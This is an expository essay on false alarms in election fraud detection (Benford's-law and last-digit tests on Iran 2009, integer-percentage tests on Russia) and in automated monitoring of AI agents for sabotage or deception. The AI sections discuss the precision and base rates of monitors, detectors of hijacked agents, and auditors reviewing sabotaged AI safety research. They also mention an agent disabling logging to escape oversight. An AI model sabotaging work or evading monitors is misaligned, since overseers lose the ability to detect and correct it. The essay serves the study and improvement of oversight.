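# False Alarms in Election Forensics and in the Monitoring of AI Systems

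## Indicators, base rates and the cost of a false alarm

Election forensics is the statistical study of vote counts and turnout for signs of fraud or error. It uses the official return from each polling station, which records how many people could vote, how many did, and how many chose each candidate. The political scientist Walter Mebane describes the aim as finding out whether a result reflects what the voters intended. His lecture slides, *Election Forensics* (Mebane, 2024), list three methods: searching the returns for "patterns that look weird", comparing the official count with a hand count, and fitting a model that estimates how many votes were fraudulent.

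Monitoring AI agents is a much newer practice. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running code, opening files and sending messages. A session is one complete run, including the agent's messages, reasoning and actions. Developers run far more sessions than people could read, so they use monitors, automated systems that score an agent's behaviour or internal states for misconduct such as sabotage or deception. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), for example, describes several layers of such checks that the company runs on its own agents.

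In both fields, investigators usually can't observe misconduct directly. The ballot is secret, so nobody can check with voters whether each vote was counted as they intended, and anyone who stuffs a ballot box tries to hide it. An AI agent's transcript shows what the agent did, but a deleted file can be sabotage, a mistake or what the user wanted. Investigators therefore rely on indicators, which are numbers or patterns that are supposed to be more common when misconduct has occurred. An indicator can produce a flag, which marks one case for review. A flag becomes an alarm when someone acts on it or makes it public, as happened in Bolivia in 2019, when a disputed statistical finding about late-counted votes contributed to a political crisis. An alarm is false if the misconduct it points to did not happen.

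### Anomaly, cause and outcome

An accusation based on data usually conflates three claims: that the data are anomalous, meaning they depart from what a model of normal data predicts; that misconduct caused the anomaly; and that the misconduct changed the outcome. Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving that the data are anomalous does not show that misconduct was the cause.

Often there is not even an anomaly to explain. In *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) examined the most widely shared statistical claims about the 2020 US presidential election and found that each supposedly anomalous fact was either false or not anomalous. One claim was that Joe Biden won only one of nineteen "bellwether" counties, which had voted for the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016. This was unsurprising because county results in 2020 closely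 followed those of 2016, when many of the nineteen had voted solidly for Donald Trump. A model that used only each county's 2016 margin predicted that Biden would win 1.65 of them.

A real anomaly may still have an innocent cause. In *Forensic Analysis of Venezuelan Elections during the Chávez Presidency*, Jiménez and Hidalgo (2014) applied forensic tests to Venezuela's national votes between 1998 and 2012. The 2005 parliamentary election was by far the most extreme case on a test of the digits in the vote counts. The opposition had boycotted that election, turnout fell to 25%, and Hugo Chávez's allies would have won easily without fraud. Jiménez and Hidalgo saw no reason to infer fraud from the result, and could not rule out that the boycott had distorted the digits.

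Voters can also produce odd patterns by voting strategically, for example by abandoning a hopeless candidate for a stronger one. Mebane concedes that this can make the results of his fraud model ambiguous. He distinguishes "procedural frauds", in which things are not done right, from "realized frauds", in which malevolent distortion of voters' intentions harms the outcome, and adds that there can be accidents.

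Whether fraud changed an outcome depends on how the number of fraudulent votes compares with the winning margin. If a candidate won by 100,000 votes and officials invented 20,000, the officials committed a crime, but the right candidate still took office. In *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*, Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues (2018) examined both whether irregularities were plausibly present in Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum and whether they could have influenced its result. In the Venezuelan case, Jiménez and Hidalgo judged unexplained changes in the electoral roll to be decisive for Chávez's majorities in 2004 and 2012, but said their results were not conclusive proof of fraud.

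The same distinction applies to an AI agent. Suppose a monitor flags a session in which the agent switched off a logging tool. The monitor's score normally measures only how unusual that action was. Whether the agent did it to escape oversight and whether any harm followed are separate questions.

### Bayes' rule when misconduct is rare

The value of a flag depends on four quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the misconduct occurs. The detection rate is the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty. A developer can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate by testing the monitor on cases with known answers. A person who receives a flag wants to know the precision, which can't be calculated without the base rate.

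Bayes' rule supplies the link. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

odds of guilt after a flag = odds of guilt before it × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often guilty cases trigger the flag than innocent ones do, and so how much one flag should change an open-minded observer's belief that a case is guilty.

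Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million sessions, and 1 in 100,000 involves misconduct. The monitor flags 95% of those sessions and 0.1% of the others. The sessions divide as follows, with figures slightly rounded.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,095 | 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Of 10,095 flags, 95 are right, a precision of 0.94%. A flag raises the odds of a real case by a factor of 950, which is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and so reach only about 1 to 105.

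A better detection rate would hardly help here, since precision would reach only 0.99% even if the monitor caught every guilty session. Halving the false-positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 1.9%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

Axelsson showed the same result for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Intrusion detection systems scan a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-positive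 rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. If the detection rate fell to 70%, 58% of alarms would still be real. If detection stayed perfect but the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and found that several systems in published tests had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

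Axelsson also considered how operators respond to false alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. Burglars had long known to tamper with alarm systems during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

Published scores for AI monitors can hide the problem, because test sets contain far more misconduct than real work does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for agents under attack or behaving abnormally, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors they tested themselves ranked an attacked session above an innocent one 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%,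 or about twelve false flags for each true one. A detector of failing agents in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had a precision between 0.97 and 0.99, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 0.87.

A detector's precision changes with the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) found that one detector averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which most or all cases were positive, but only 18.3% on a dataset in which 10.5% were positive. Bayes' rule had predicted 17.7%. Evaluators can easily account for this by stating the base rate and computing the precision for it, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, does.

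The base-rate problem also applies to human auditors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors thought sabotage at least as likely as not in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 assignments were sabotaged, auditors would flag about 55 sabotaged assignments and 3,435 honest ones.

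The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases a monitor is given. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With the attack rate held at 2%, that difference alone lowered precision from 11.7% to 3.9%. A developer who measures false positives on easy traffic will underestimate the rate for difficult cases, which are the ones people argue over.

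Elections have the opposite problem, because misconduct at polling stations is probably more common than 1 in 100,000 but there is no complete record of where it occurred. Mebane uses court decisions as a substitute. Mexico's electoral court annulled the vote at 716 of 130,788 polling stations in the 2006 presidential election, about 0.5%, and Ugandan courts confirmed malpractice at 355 of 19,786 in the same year, about 1.8%. His model, applied to the Ugandan election, classed 4,625 polling stations as having some fraud. Its estimates were higher where courts had confirmed malpractice, which is evidence that it detects some real malpractice. But the gap between 355 and 4,625 could mean that the model raises many false flags or that the courts found only a fraction of the fraud, and it is impossible to tell which from the returns alone.

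### What a p-value means, and what many tests do to it

Accusations of election fraud tend to come with a p-value. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The statistician Philip Stark (2016) explained in a comment on the statement that if the p-value is small, either the explanation being tested is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened.

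A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the case is innocent. Calculating the probability that the case is innocent also requires the base rate and an estimate of how often guilty cases produce similar data. A p-value of 0.001 therefore does not mean a 0.1% chance of innocence. The monitor above flags 1 innocent session in 1,000, so a flag corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.001, yet 99% of the flagged sessions are innocent.

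Statistical tests for wrongdoing often test a hypothesis that can be false even when nobody has done anything wrong. After the 2020 election, the state of Texas went to court with an expert report by Charles Cicchetti and presented it as showing a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that Biden had won legitimately. Eggers and colleagues explain that Cicchetti had instead tested whether Biden's expected vote total in a given state was equal to Hillary Clinton's four years earlier. In Arizona, Biden took 49.4% of 3.33 million votes and Clinton 44.6% of 2.41 million, so that hypothesis is clearly false, but its falsity isn't evidence of fraud. Eggers and colleagues ran the same test on other elections since 1960, and it flagged 1,488 of 1,498 combinations of state and year. If nearly all of those elections were honest, the test has a false-positive rate of about 99% and a likelihood ratio of about one,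 so its result shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether fraud occurred.

In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association warns that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. Venezuela's elections had between 20,000 and 39,000 voting units. Jiménez and Hidalgo report p-values of 0.000 for the digit test in all thirteen of their datasets when they included every unit with at least ten votes for Chávez. One of the thirteen was the 1998 presidential election, which international observers and the political parties accepted as fair.

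The same election shows how much a test result can depend on the analyst's choices. Jiménez and Hidalgo also calculated a Bayesian measure of the probability that the digits fitted the expected pattern. For 1998 it was close to 0 with the ten-vote cut-off and close to 1 when they kept only units with at least a hundred votes for Chávez. When they combined the units into polling centres, the p-value rose to 0.41. They give reasons for preferring the hundred-vote cut-off, but an analyst who wanted a particular conclusion could have reported only the version that supported it.

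Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging an honest election. With twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a hundred, it is over 99%. Tests on a single dataset are rarely independent. When they overlap, the chance of any alarm is usually lower, but alarms tend to occur together, so a reader can mistake several alarms caused by the same coincidence for separate pieces of evidence.

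Analysts can correct for this if they know how many tests were run. With twenty tests, requiring a p-value below 0.0025 (5% divided by twenty) from each brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, though the stricter level will miss more real fraud. The correction fails when nobody kept count. After a disputed election, thousands of people may search the returns, and those who find nothing odd do not post about it. Wasserstein and Lazar say that analysts should disclose every hypothesis they explored, because reporting only the striking p-values makes those values "essentially uninterpretable". False alarms also add up across the checks used to monitor AI systems. A developer who runs five independent checks on every session, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, has a combined rate of about 0.5%.

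### When to act on a flag

A probability of guilt does not yet say what to do. That depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability of guilt, C_false the cost of acting against an innocent case, and C_miss the cost of leaving a guilty one alone, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

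p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for raising an alarm is 50% if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, and it rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

Much of the harm from a false alarm is political. Beyond the time wasted on checking, it can lead to lost trust, an unjust accusation, unrest or a discredited monitor. Some of this harm falls on later cases that are sound. *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2012) argues that the fraud allegations of 2004 had substance, and therefore objects to the poor statistics others had used to support them, on the grounds that inaccurate analyses only cause well-founded allegations to be undervalued. On this account, a false alarm makes a later miss more likely, and accusers who believe in their cause have the most reason to be careful.

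A threshold of 90% is very hard to meet when misconduct is rare. In the example with 10 million sessions, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 950,000. Adding a second check is more practical. If reviewers examined all 10,095 flagged sessions with a method as accurate as the monitor and independent of it, about 90 guilty sessions and 10 innocent ones would be flagged again, which is 90% precision. This independence is hard to achieve. If a session looks bad because the user asked the agent to delete some files, it will look just as bad to a second model that reads the same transcript. A useful second check uses new information, such as the user's original request or, in an election, the paper ballots. The 2012 study of Venezuela likewise treats a full audit as the main way to reconcile the parties to a suspect election, and statistics as the fallback when no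 audit is possible.

These are all reasons for caution, but caution also does harm. A missed fraud can leave a stolen election standing. If the truth then comes out, the authority can lose its legitimacy, which is the acceptance of its decisions as rightful even by those who lose from them. Indicators are sometimes right. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) covers municipal elections in which every polling station had both a statistical analysis and recorded evidence of fraud or its absence. The two largely agreed, so officials who dismissed the statistics there would have been wrong. Alvarez, Adams-Cohen and colleagues also argue in *Securing American Elections* (2020) that data-driven monitoring before, during and after election day can improve confidence in American elections.

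If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting drops from 50% to 10%. The probability of guilt in the example is 0.94%, so acting on every flag would be justified only if a miss were about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in computer security, where responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

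The same evidence can justify one response and not another, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what is done about it. Having someone read a flagged transcript wastes only ten minutes if the flag is false, so a probability under 1% can be enough when the possible misconduct is serious. Wrongly pausing an agent in the middle of a customer's work does more harm. Wrongly accusing an electoral commission of theft in public does far more, so the accusation calls for a probability well above one half. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. A losing candidate who wrongly alleges fraud may suffer almost nothing, while election officials and voters suffer a great deal, so a threshold that suits the accuser can be much too low for everyone else.

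## Number-pattern tests in Iran and Russia

An official who fakes an election result has to produce numbers, and people are bad at inventing numbers that look natural. Statisticians have tried to exploit this with two kinds of test. Digit tests examine single digits of the vote counts, such as how many counts end in 7. Percentage tests examine the turnout and vote shares calculated from the counts. Analysts used digit tests to allege fraud in Iran's 2009 presidential election, but their evidence was much weaker than the probabilities they quoted implied. The percentage tests that others applied to Russian elections have withstood scrutiny better, mainly because the best of them is designed to detect one particular kind of cheating.

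### Benford's law

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers:

P(first digit = d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) illustrates the pattern with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. Its value takes twelve months to climb from $100 to $200, about seven to climb from $200 to $300, and less than two to climb from $900 to $1,000. An investor who wrote down the value every month would record far more numbers beginning with 1 than with 9.

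Benford's law works best for numbers that spread over several powers of ten, as the populations of towns do. Vote counts usually don't spread that widely across precincts, the small areas that each have one polling place. After the 2020 US presidential election, people who believed that Joe Biden had won by fraud circulated charts showing that the first digits of precinct counts in American cities broke Benford's law. The charts were not evidence of fraud, because precincts within a city tend to be of similar size. If every precinct records between 600 and 900 votes and a candidate wins 70% to 90% of them, the candidate's counts all lie between 420 and 810, and none begins with 1. *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (Eigen and Dayaratna, 2026) likewise notes that precinct returns often lack the spread that first-digit tests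 need. Mebane examined some of the 2020 data sets and found essentially no evidence of fraud in them.

Mebane had given up on first digits years earlier and tested the second digit instead. Counts between 420 and 810 can have any second digit, so similar precinct sizes do less damage. Benford's law gives the second digit's probabilities as

P(second digit = d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)),

where the sum runs over the nine possible first digits k. These probabilities are much flatter, from 12.0% for 0 down to 8.5% for 9, with an average second digit of 4.187. An analyst counts how often each second digit occurs and uses a chi-squared test, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected frequencies, each divided by the expected frequency. A large total means a poor fit.

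The test is attractive because it needs only the published returns. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* names low cost as the main appeal of digit tests, and notes that they depend on assumptions about what honest results look like. Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, recalls writing in 2006 that the second-digit test showed "strong promise to become a standard tool", but also that it could miss some frauds and give significant results when there was no fraud.

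### Last digits and invented numbers

The last digit of a vote count is nearly random. Whether a candidate gets 271 votes at a polling station or 278 depends on chance events, such as which voters are ill that day, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear last in about a tenth of the counts. Beber and Scacco (2012) proved in *What the Numbers Say* that this holds for a wide class of distributions, under much weaker assumptions than Benford's law requires. The pattern fails if the counts fall within a very narrow range or if many of them have only one or two digits.

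Unlike the second-digit test, this test is based on an explanation of why fraud should leave a trace. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are bad at making up random digits. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 university students each wrote a sequence of 25 digits. About 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen in only 8% of randomly generated sequences. Subjects in several experiments preferred 1, 2 and 3, and neither scientific training nor payment for good performance removed the biases. A similar pattern appeared in three American research misconduct cases in which the researchers admitted wrongdoing. The last digits of the suspect data were unevenly distributed, while those of unsuspected data from the same cases were not.

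Beber and Scacco also look at the last two digits together. If the digits are independent, and 0 counts as a neighbour of 9, then 10% of pairs should be identical, 20% should be neighbours and 70% should be further apart. People who make up numbers write too many neighbouring pairs and too few pairs that are identical or further apart.

As a check, Beber and Scacco applied the test to Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, where nobody had alleged fraud. Across 5,976 wards, each last digit appeared about equally often. They found substantial evidence of manipulation in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election and Senegal's of 2007, in line with what observers had expected. But the test can only detect fraud when officials make up vote counts in their heads. The last digits will look normal if somebody stuffs a ballot box and the staff then count the ballots correctly, or if a forger uses a random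 number generator to produce the counts.

### Iran, June 2009

Iran held a presidential election on 12 June 2009. Officials gave the incumbent, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, 63.3% of 38.8 million valid votes and his main rival, Mir-Hossein Mousavi, 34.2%, according to *Fraud in the 2009 Presidential Election in Iran?* in the statistics magazine Chance. The losing candidates refused to accept the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's 2009 Presidential Elections* describes demonstrations larger than any since the 1979 revolution.

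Eight days after the vote, Beber and Scacco argued in their Washington Post article *The Devil Is in the Digits* (2009) that the figures left "very little room for reasonable doubt". They had tested the candidates' totals in each province, 116 numbers in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Too many 7s make 2 students certain that Iranian vote was rigged* (2009) reports their findings that 17% of the numbers ended in 7 and only 4% in 5, and that fewer than four in a hundred honest elections would produce two such departures. The last two digits were also adjacent or identical too often. Discover's *Can Number-Crunching Reveal Whether Iran's Election Was Rigged?* reports that 62% of the pairs were further apart, compared with an expected 70%, and that the probability of such a shortfall was about 4%. Beber and Scacco put the probability that a fair election would show both anomalies at less than 0.5%.

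A reader named Keenan repeated the calculation and got a joint probability of 0.13%. In an exchange that Discover published, Beber agreed that Keenan was right, so by its own reasoning the article had understated its case. But the remark about the bet wrongly treats a p-value as the probability that the election was fair.

The sample was also very small. About twenty of the 116 numbers (17%) ended in 7, compared with the twelve or so expected from even frequencies, so the spike consisted of roughly eight extra numbers. The analysts also had many other patterns to choose from, such as the number of zeros and fives or the most common digit alone. A commenter on the blog post *Twenty-five Is Not a Random Number* (2009) objected that the article did not test whether last digits were evenly distributed, and that the analysts' own paper on Nigeria had led readers to expect too many 1s, 2s and 3s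 in faked numbers, whereas Iran had too many 7s. People in the experiments differed in their favourite digits, so this mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but a theory that allows any digit to be the favourite is easier to satisfy by chance.

When county-level counts became available, Scacco and Beber ran preliminary tests on them and reported that the last digits did not look fraudulent. They suggested that a fraud directed from the Interior Ministry could explain why the provincial figures looked suspicious and the county figures did not, but said that they could "only speculate". Such a fraud is possible, but a digit test can't do much to settle the matter if suspicious digits support the allegation and clean digits don't count against it.

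Other analysts looked at the leading digits. Roukema (2009), in *A first-digit anomaly in the 2009 Iranian presidential election*, used the counts from 366 voting areas, which ranged from about ten thousand to about a million voters. He simulated new results by giving each area a vote share taken from an area of similar size, and recorded how often each first digit appeared, rather than simply assuming that Benford's law applied. He calibrated the method on five earlier elections in France, Iran, Poland and Brazil. Mehdi Karroubi, a candidate with less than 1% of the vote, had too many counts beginning with 7, an excess with a probability below 0.15%. Roukema's baseline was more careful than that of most digit tests, and he designed it to miss anomalies rather than report false ones. Still, the result does little to explain why anyone would have favoured 7s for a candidate who came last.

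Mebane's second-digit test found nothing significant in the same 366 areas. *Note on the presidential election in Iran, June 2009* (Mebane 2009) reported chi-squared values of 6.96 for Ahmadinejad, 13.34 for Mousavi, 6.62 for Karroubi and 17.08 for the fourth candidate, Mohsen Rezaei. The threshold was 21.03 after a correction for testing four candidates. Rezaei's value exceeded the uncorrected threshold, so an analyst who ignored the correction could have announced an anomaly. Mebane also warned that a nonsignificant result meant little, because town totals tend to fit Benford's law even when there are many local problems.

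He put more weight on a statistical model that predicted each town's vote from the first round of the 2005 election and the change in turnout. The model fitted Ahmadinejad's votes badly in 172 of the 320 towns that Mebane could match, and in most of those towns Ahmadinejad did better than predicted. Mebane read this as "moderately strong support" for a diagnosis of significant fraud. That reading is open to doubt, because a model based on a seven-candidate race can fail four years later for political reasons. A simpler model earlier in the same note had produced the opposite pattern, with Ahmadinejad below the prediction in all 54 badly fitted towns, and Mebane had found that unusual too. He reached a stronger conclusion after results for individual ballot boxes appeared. The blog post *Mebane* (2009) quotes him as concluding that there had been "extensive ballot box stuffing" for Ahmadinejad,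 without which the election should have gone to at least a runoff.

HeraldNet's *Hard evidence of rigged Iranian election is lacking* mentions other grounds for suspicion. Officials had counted millions of handwritten ballots within hours, and opposition candidates did poorly even in their home provinces. The HeraldNet piece also reports evidence that Ahmadinejad simply won, and describes the case for a rigged result as far from ironclad. The digit-based alarms over Iran were premature, but nobody has shown that they were false. Beber and Scacco published after the protests had started, so their article added a precise-looking number to an existing dispute.

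### Do digit tests separate honest counts from fraudulent ones?

Deckert and colleagues argue that the second-digit test lacks a theory to explain why honest votes should follow Benford's law in the second digit, or why fraud should disturb the pattern. Fraud might even improve the fit. The usual mathematical justification for Benford's law is that mixtures of many unrelated random processes tend towards it, and hundreds of local officials each cheating in their own way would add more such processes.

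To see how the test performs, Deckert and colleagues simulated elections with 1,000 precincts each. Voters held positions on two political issues and, if they voted, chose whichever of two candidates was closer to their positions. The winner took between 52% and 66% of the vote. In the fraudulent versions, a random 0% to 30% of the loser's votes in each precinct went to the winner. The test flagged a candidate's counts if their average second digit differed from 4.187 at the 1% significance level. The last row of the table includes only the precincts of the most realistic size from the row above it.

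| Simulated precincts | Honest counts flagged | Fraudulent counts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Varying sizes | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |
| Varying sizes, average 1,000 voters | 26 of 70 (37%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |

The likelihood ratio is about 1.2 when sizes vary, so a flag should barely change anyone's opinion. It falls to 0.9 when sizes are equal, which makes a flag very weak evidence of honesty.

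Deckert and colleagues also tried the test on Ukraine, where they had good evidence of what had happened. In the November 2004 presidential runoff, officials added about 1.1 million votes for Viktor Yanukovych that had never appeared on the computers of the outgoing president's office. The Supreme Court annulled the result, and observers reported few irregularities in the repeat vote that December. The test appears to have detected nothing unusual in either round. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in the fraudulent round and 4.39 in the clean one. The clean round fitted the expected pattern worse, but with only 755 counties, chance alone would typically move these averages by about 0.1.

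The Ukrainian parliamentary election of 2007 is a harder case for the test's defenders. In about 350 precincts of the Donetsk region, officials moved at least 100,000 votes from Yanukovych's party to its allies, the Socialists, to help them reach the 3% threshold for seats. Up to 80% of the Socialists' official votes there were false. Anyone relying on the test would have suspected the wrong party, because the Socialists' average second digit was 4.08, close to the expected value, while that of Yanukovych's party, which had lost at most a tenth of its votes, was 3.66.

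In his reply, Mebane accepted the main conclusion. He wrote that an average that differs from 4.187 "is not evidence that the vote counts are affected by fraud" and that the test needs a theory. He gave his own example of a false alarm, saying that presidential vote counts in Los Angeles in 2000 and 2004 had departed strongly from the expected digits, although no reasonable person believed that massive fraud had gone unnoticed there.

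He objected that his critics' simulation used normal distributions, whose second digits do not generally follow Benford's law, so it was bound to make the test look bad, and that nobody had shown it resembled a real election. He also objected that precincts with 10,000 or 20,000 voters don't exist, and that the 2004 data were for counties, while he had designed the test for precincts. His point about precinct size is fair, but the test did no better in simulated precincts of about 1,000 voters. His point about normal distributions is stronger, and it means the error rates in the table may not hold for real elections.

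Mebane proposed that the expected digits depend on how people vote. Where they vote strategically, honest counts may have a different average digit, and fraud would be a departure from that average. This would make a simple test depend on a good model of the particular election, and he called its usefulness an open question. In a later report, quoted in *Sociophysics in the mexican case* (2014), he was more negative, writing that the claim that departures from Benford's law indicate fraud "generally fails".

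### Whole percentages in Russia

Russia's election commission published results from all of the country's polling stations, about 95,000, while critics repeatedly accused it of falsifying elections. Researchers noticed early that the figures contained too many round numbers. *Elections in Russia, 1991-2008* (2016) describes abnormal spikes in the number of stations whose turnout was an exact multiple of five, but cautions that such anomalies do not prove abuse, since they could have innocent explanations.

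Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints*, turned the observation into a test. They assume that higher authorities judge a polling station by its turnout and the winner's share, so an official who wants to please them picks an appealing percentage, such as 75% or 80%, and adjusts the number of ballots to reach it. If many officials do this, more stations will report whole percentages than chance would produce.

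Kobak and colleagues called a station "integer" if its turnout or the leading candidate's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. In an honest election, each figure has roughly a one in ten chance of being that close, so about 19% of stations should be integer stations. The exact proportion depends on station size, since every possible turnout at a station with 100 voters is a whole percentage. They therefore excluded stations with fewer than 100 voters, as well as those reporting a figure above 99%, and simulated results at the rest.

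The simulation starts from each station's size and reported result. At a station with 1,000 registered voters and 60% turnout, each simulated voter has a 60% chance of turning up, independently of the others. The simulated turnout is typically within about 1.5 points of 60%, and nothing in the simulation favors whole percentages. The computer draws the leader's votes in the same way, counts the integer stations across the country, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The 10,000 totals show how many integer stations could arise by chance.

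In 2000 and 2003 the real number fell well within this range. In all five federal elections from 2004 to 2012 it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations, which gives a p-value below 0.0001. The excess was usually around 1,000 stations, and nearly 2,000 in 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev won the presidency. The spikes appeared only above about 70% and were tallest at multiples of five. Each spike rose steeply at the whole number and tailed off above it, which fits officials trying to reach a target and not minding if they slightly exceeded it.

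Kobak and colleagues then tested harmless explanations. Rounding by tired staff, who might write 700 instead of 697, explained little of the excess. Official station reports in Russia list ballots, not percentages, and a whole percentage usually requires a count that isn't round. At a station with 974 voters, for example, a turnout of 70% takes 682 ballots. When they removed every station with a relevant count ending in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. Families who vote together would make the simulated results more variable, but simulations with groups of up to ten voters produced no excess. Half percentages, such as 70.5%, showed no significant excess in any year. The same method found nothing unusual in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland, where the number of integer stations was very close to the simulated average.

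The Russian test is better founded than the digit tests applied to Iran. It is based on a motive and an action, which together predict where the excess should appear. The expected number comes from simulated elections based on the stations' own sizes and results, rather than from a general law about digits, so the simulations contain the same quirks of arithmetic as the real election. The test also raised no false alarms when it was applied to three other countries.

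Kobak and colleagues also claim less for their test. They say it can't measure the total effect of falsification, because some ballots at dishonest stations are genuine and some dishonest stations don't report whole percentages. Even at its peak in 2008, the excess of whole percentages amounted to about 2% of stations, in an election that Medvedev officially won with 71% of the vote. The test gives strong evidence that officials manipulated results, but it can't show that the manipulation changed who won.

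Passing a test doesn't show that an election was honest, either. The whole-percentage test found nothing unusual in the 2000 election, but Deckert and colleagues quote a senior election official in the republic of Tatarstan who said of it, "there has been fraud of course".

### Turnout and vote share together

A second kind of evidence from Russia comes from plotting each polling station's turnout against the winner's share of the vote. Stuffing ballots for the winner raises both. If 500 of 1,000 registered voters turn up and 250 of them support the winner, turnout and vote share are both 50%. Adding 200 ballots for the winner raises turnout to 70% and the winner's share to 64%. When many stations are stuffed to different degrees, the points on the plot stretch into a diagonal band towards the top right corner.

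Klimek, Yegorov, Hanel and Thurner proposed in 2012 that Russian results contained two kinds of fraud. According to Kobak and colleagues' summary of that work, "incremental fraud" is the stuffing just described and produces a very high correlation between turnout and vote share. "Extreme fraud" occurs when stations report almost 100% turnout and almost 100% of the vote for the leader, which creates a separate cluster in the corner of the plot. Russian elections after 2004 show both features.

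Honest voting can also produce a correlation between turnout and a party's share of the vote. Rural districts may have higher turnout and more conservative voters than cities. People in a close-knit community may all vote, and vote alike, because their neighbours do. Where a governing party is good at getting its supporters to the polls, both turnout and its share will rise. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that social and geographical differences could in principle explain such anomalies, so they wanted an indicator that these differences could not produce, and chose an unusually high number of whole-number percentages in the results.

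Some comparisons leave fewer innocent explanations. *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (2012) reports that results differed substantially between polling stations that used paper and those with electronic equipment. This difference is suspicious if the two kinds of station serve similar voters, though electronic equipment may be more common in cities.

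The two kinds of evidence also come mostly from the same regions. Kobak and colleagues found that 15 of Russia's 83 regions, with about 30% of the voters, accounted for most of the excess of whole percentages. When they left those regions out, the spikes almost disappeared, the cluster near 100% vanished and the correlation between turnout and vote share became much weaker. This makes fraud a more plausible explanation of the turnout pattern in those regions, because the whole percentages are independent evidence of it. It doesn't show how much of the correlation is due to fraud, or whether a similar correlation in another country is a sign of fraud.

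### What happened as detection improved

Falsifiers can learn from being caught. After protests over the 2011 parliamentary election, the authorities broadcast live video from most polling stations during the 2012 presidential election, and volunteers watched many of the broadcasts, but the excess of whole percentages persisted. In 2020 Russia introduced voting over several days, which kept ballots in polling stations overnight and opened another way to cheat.

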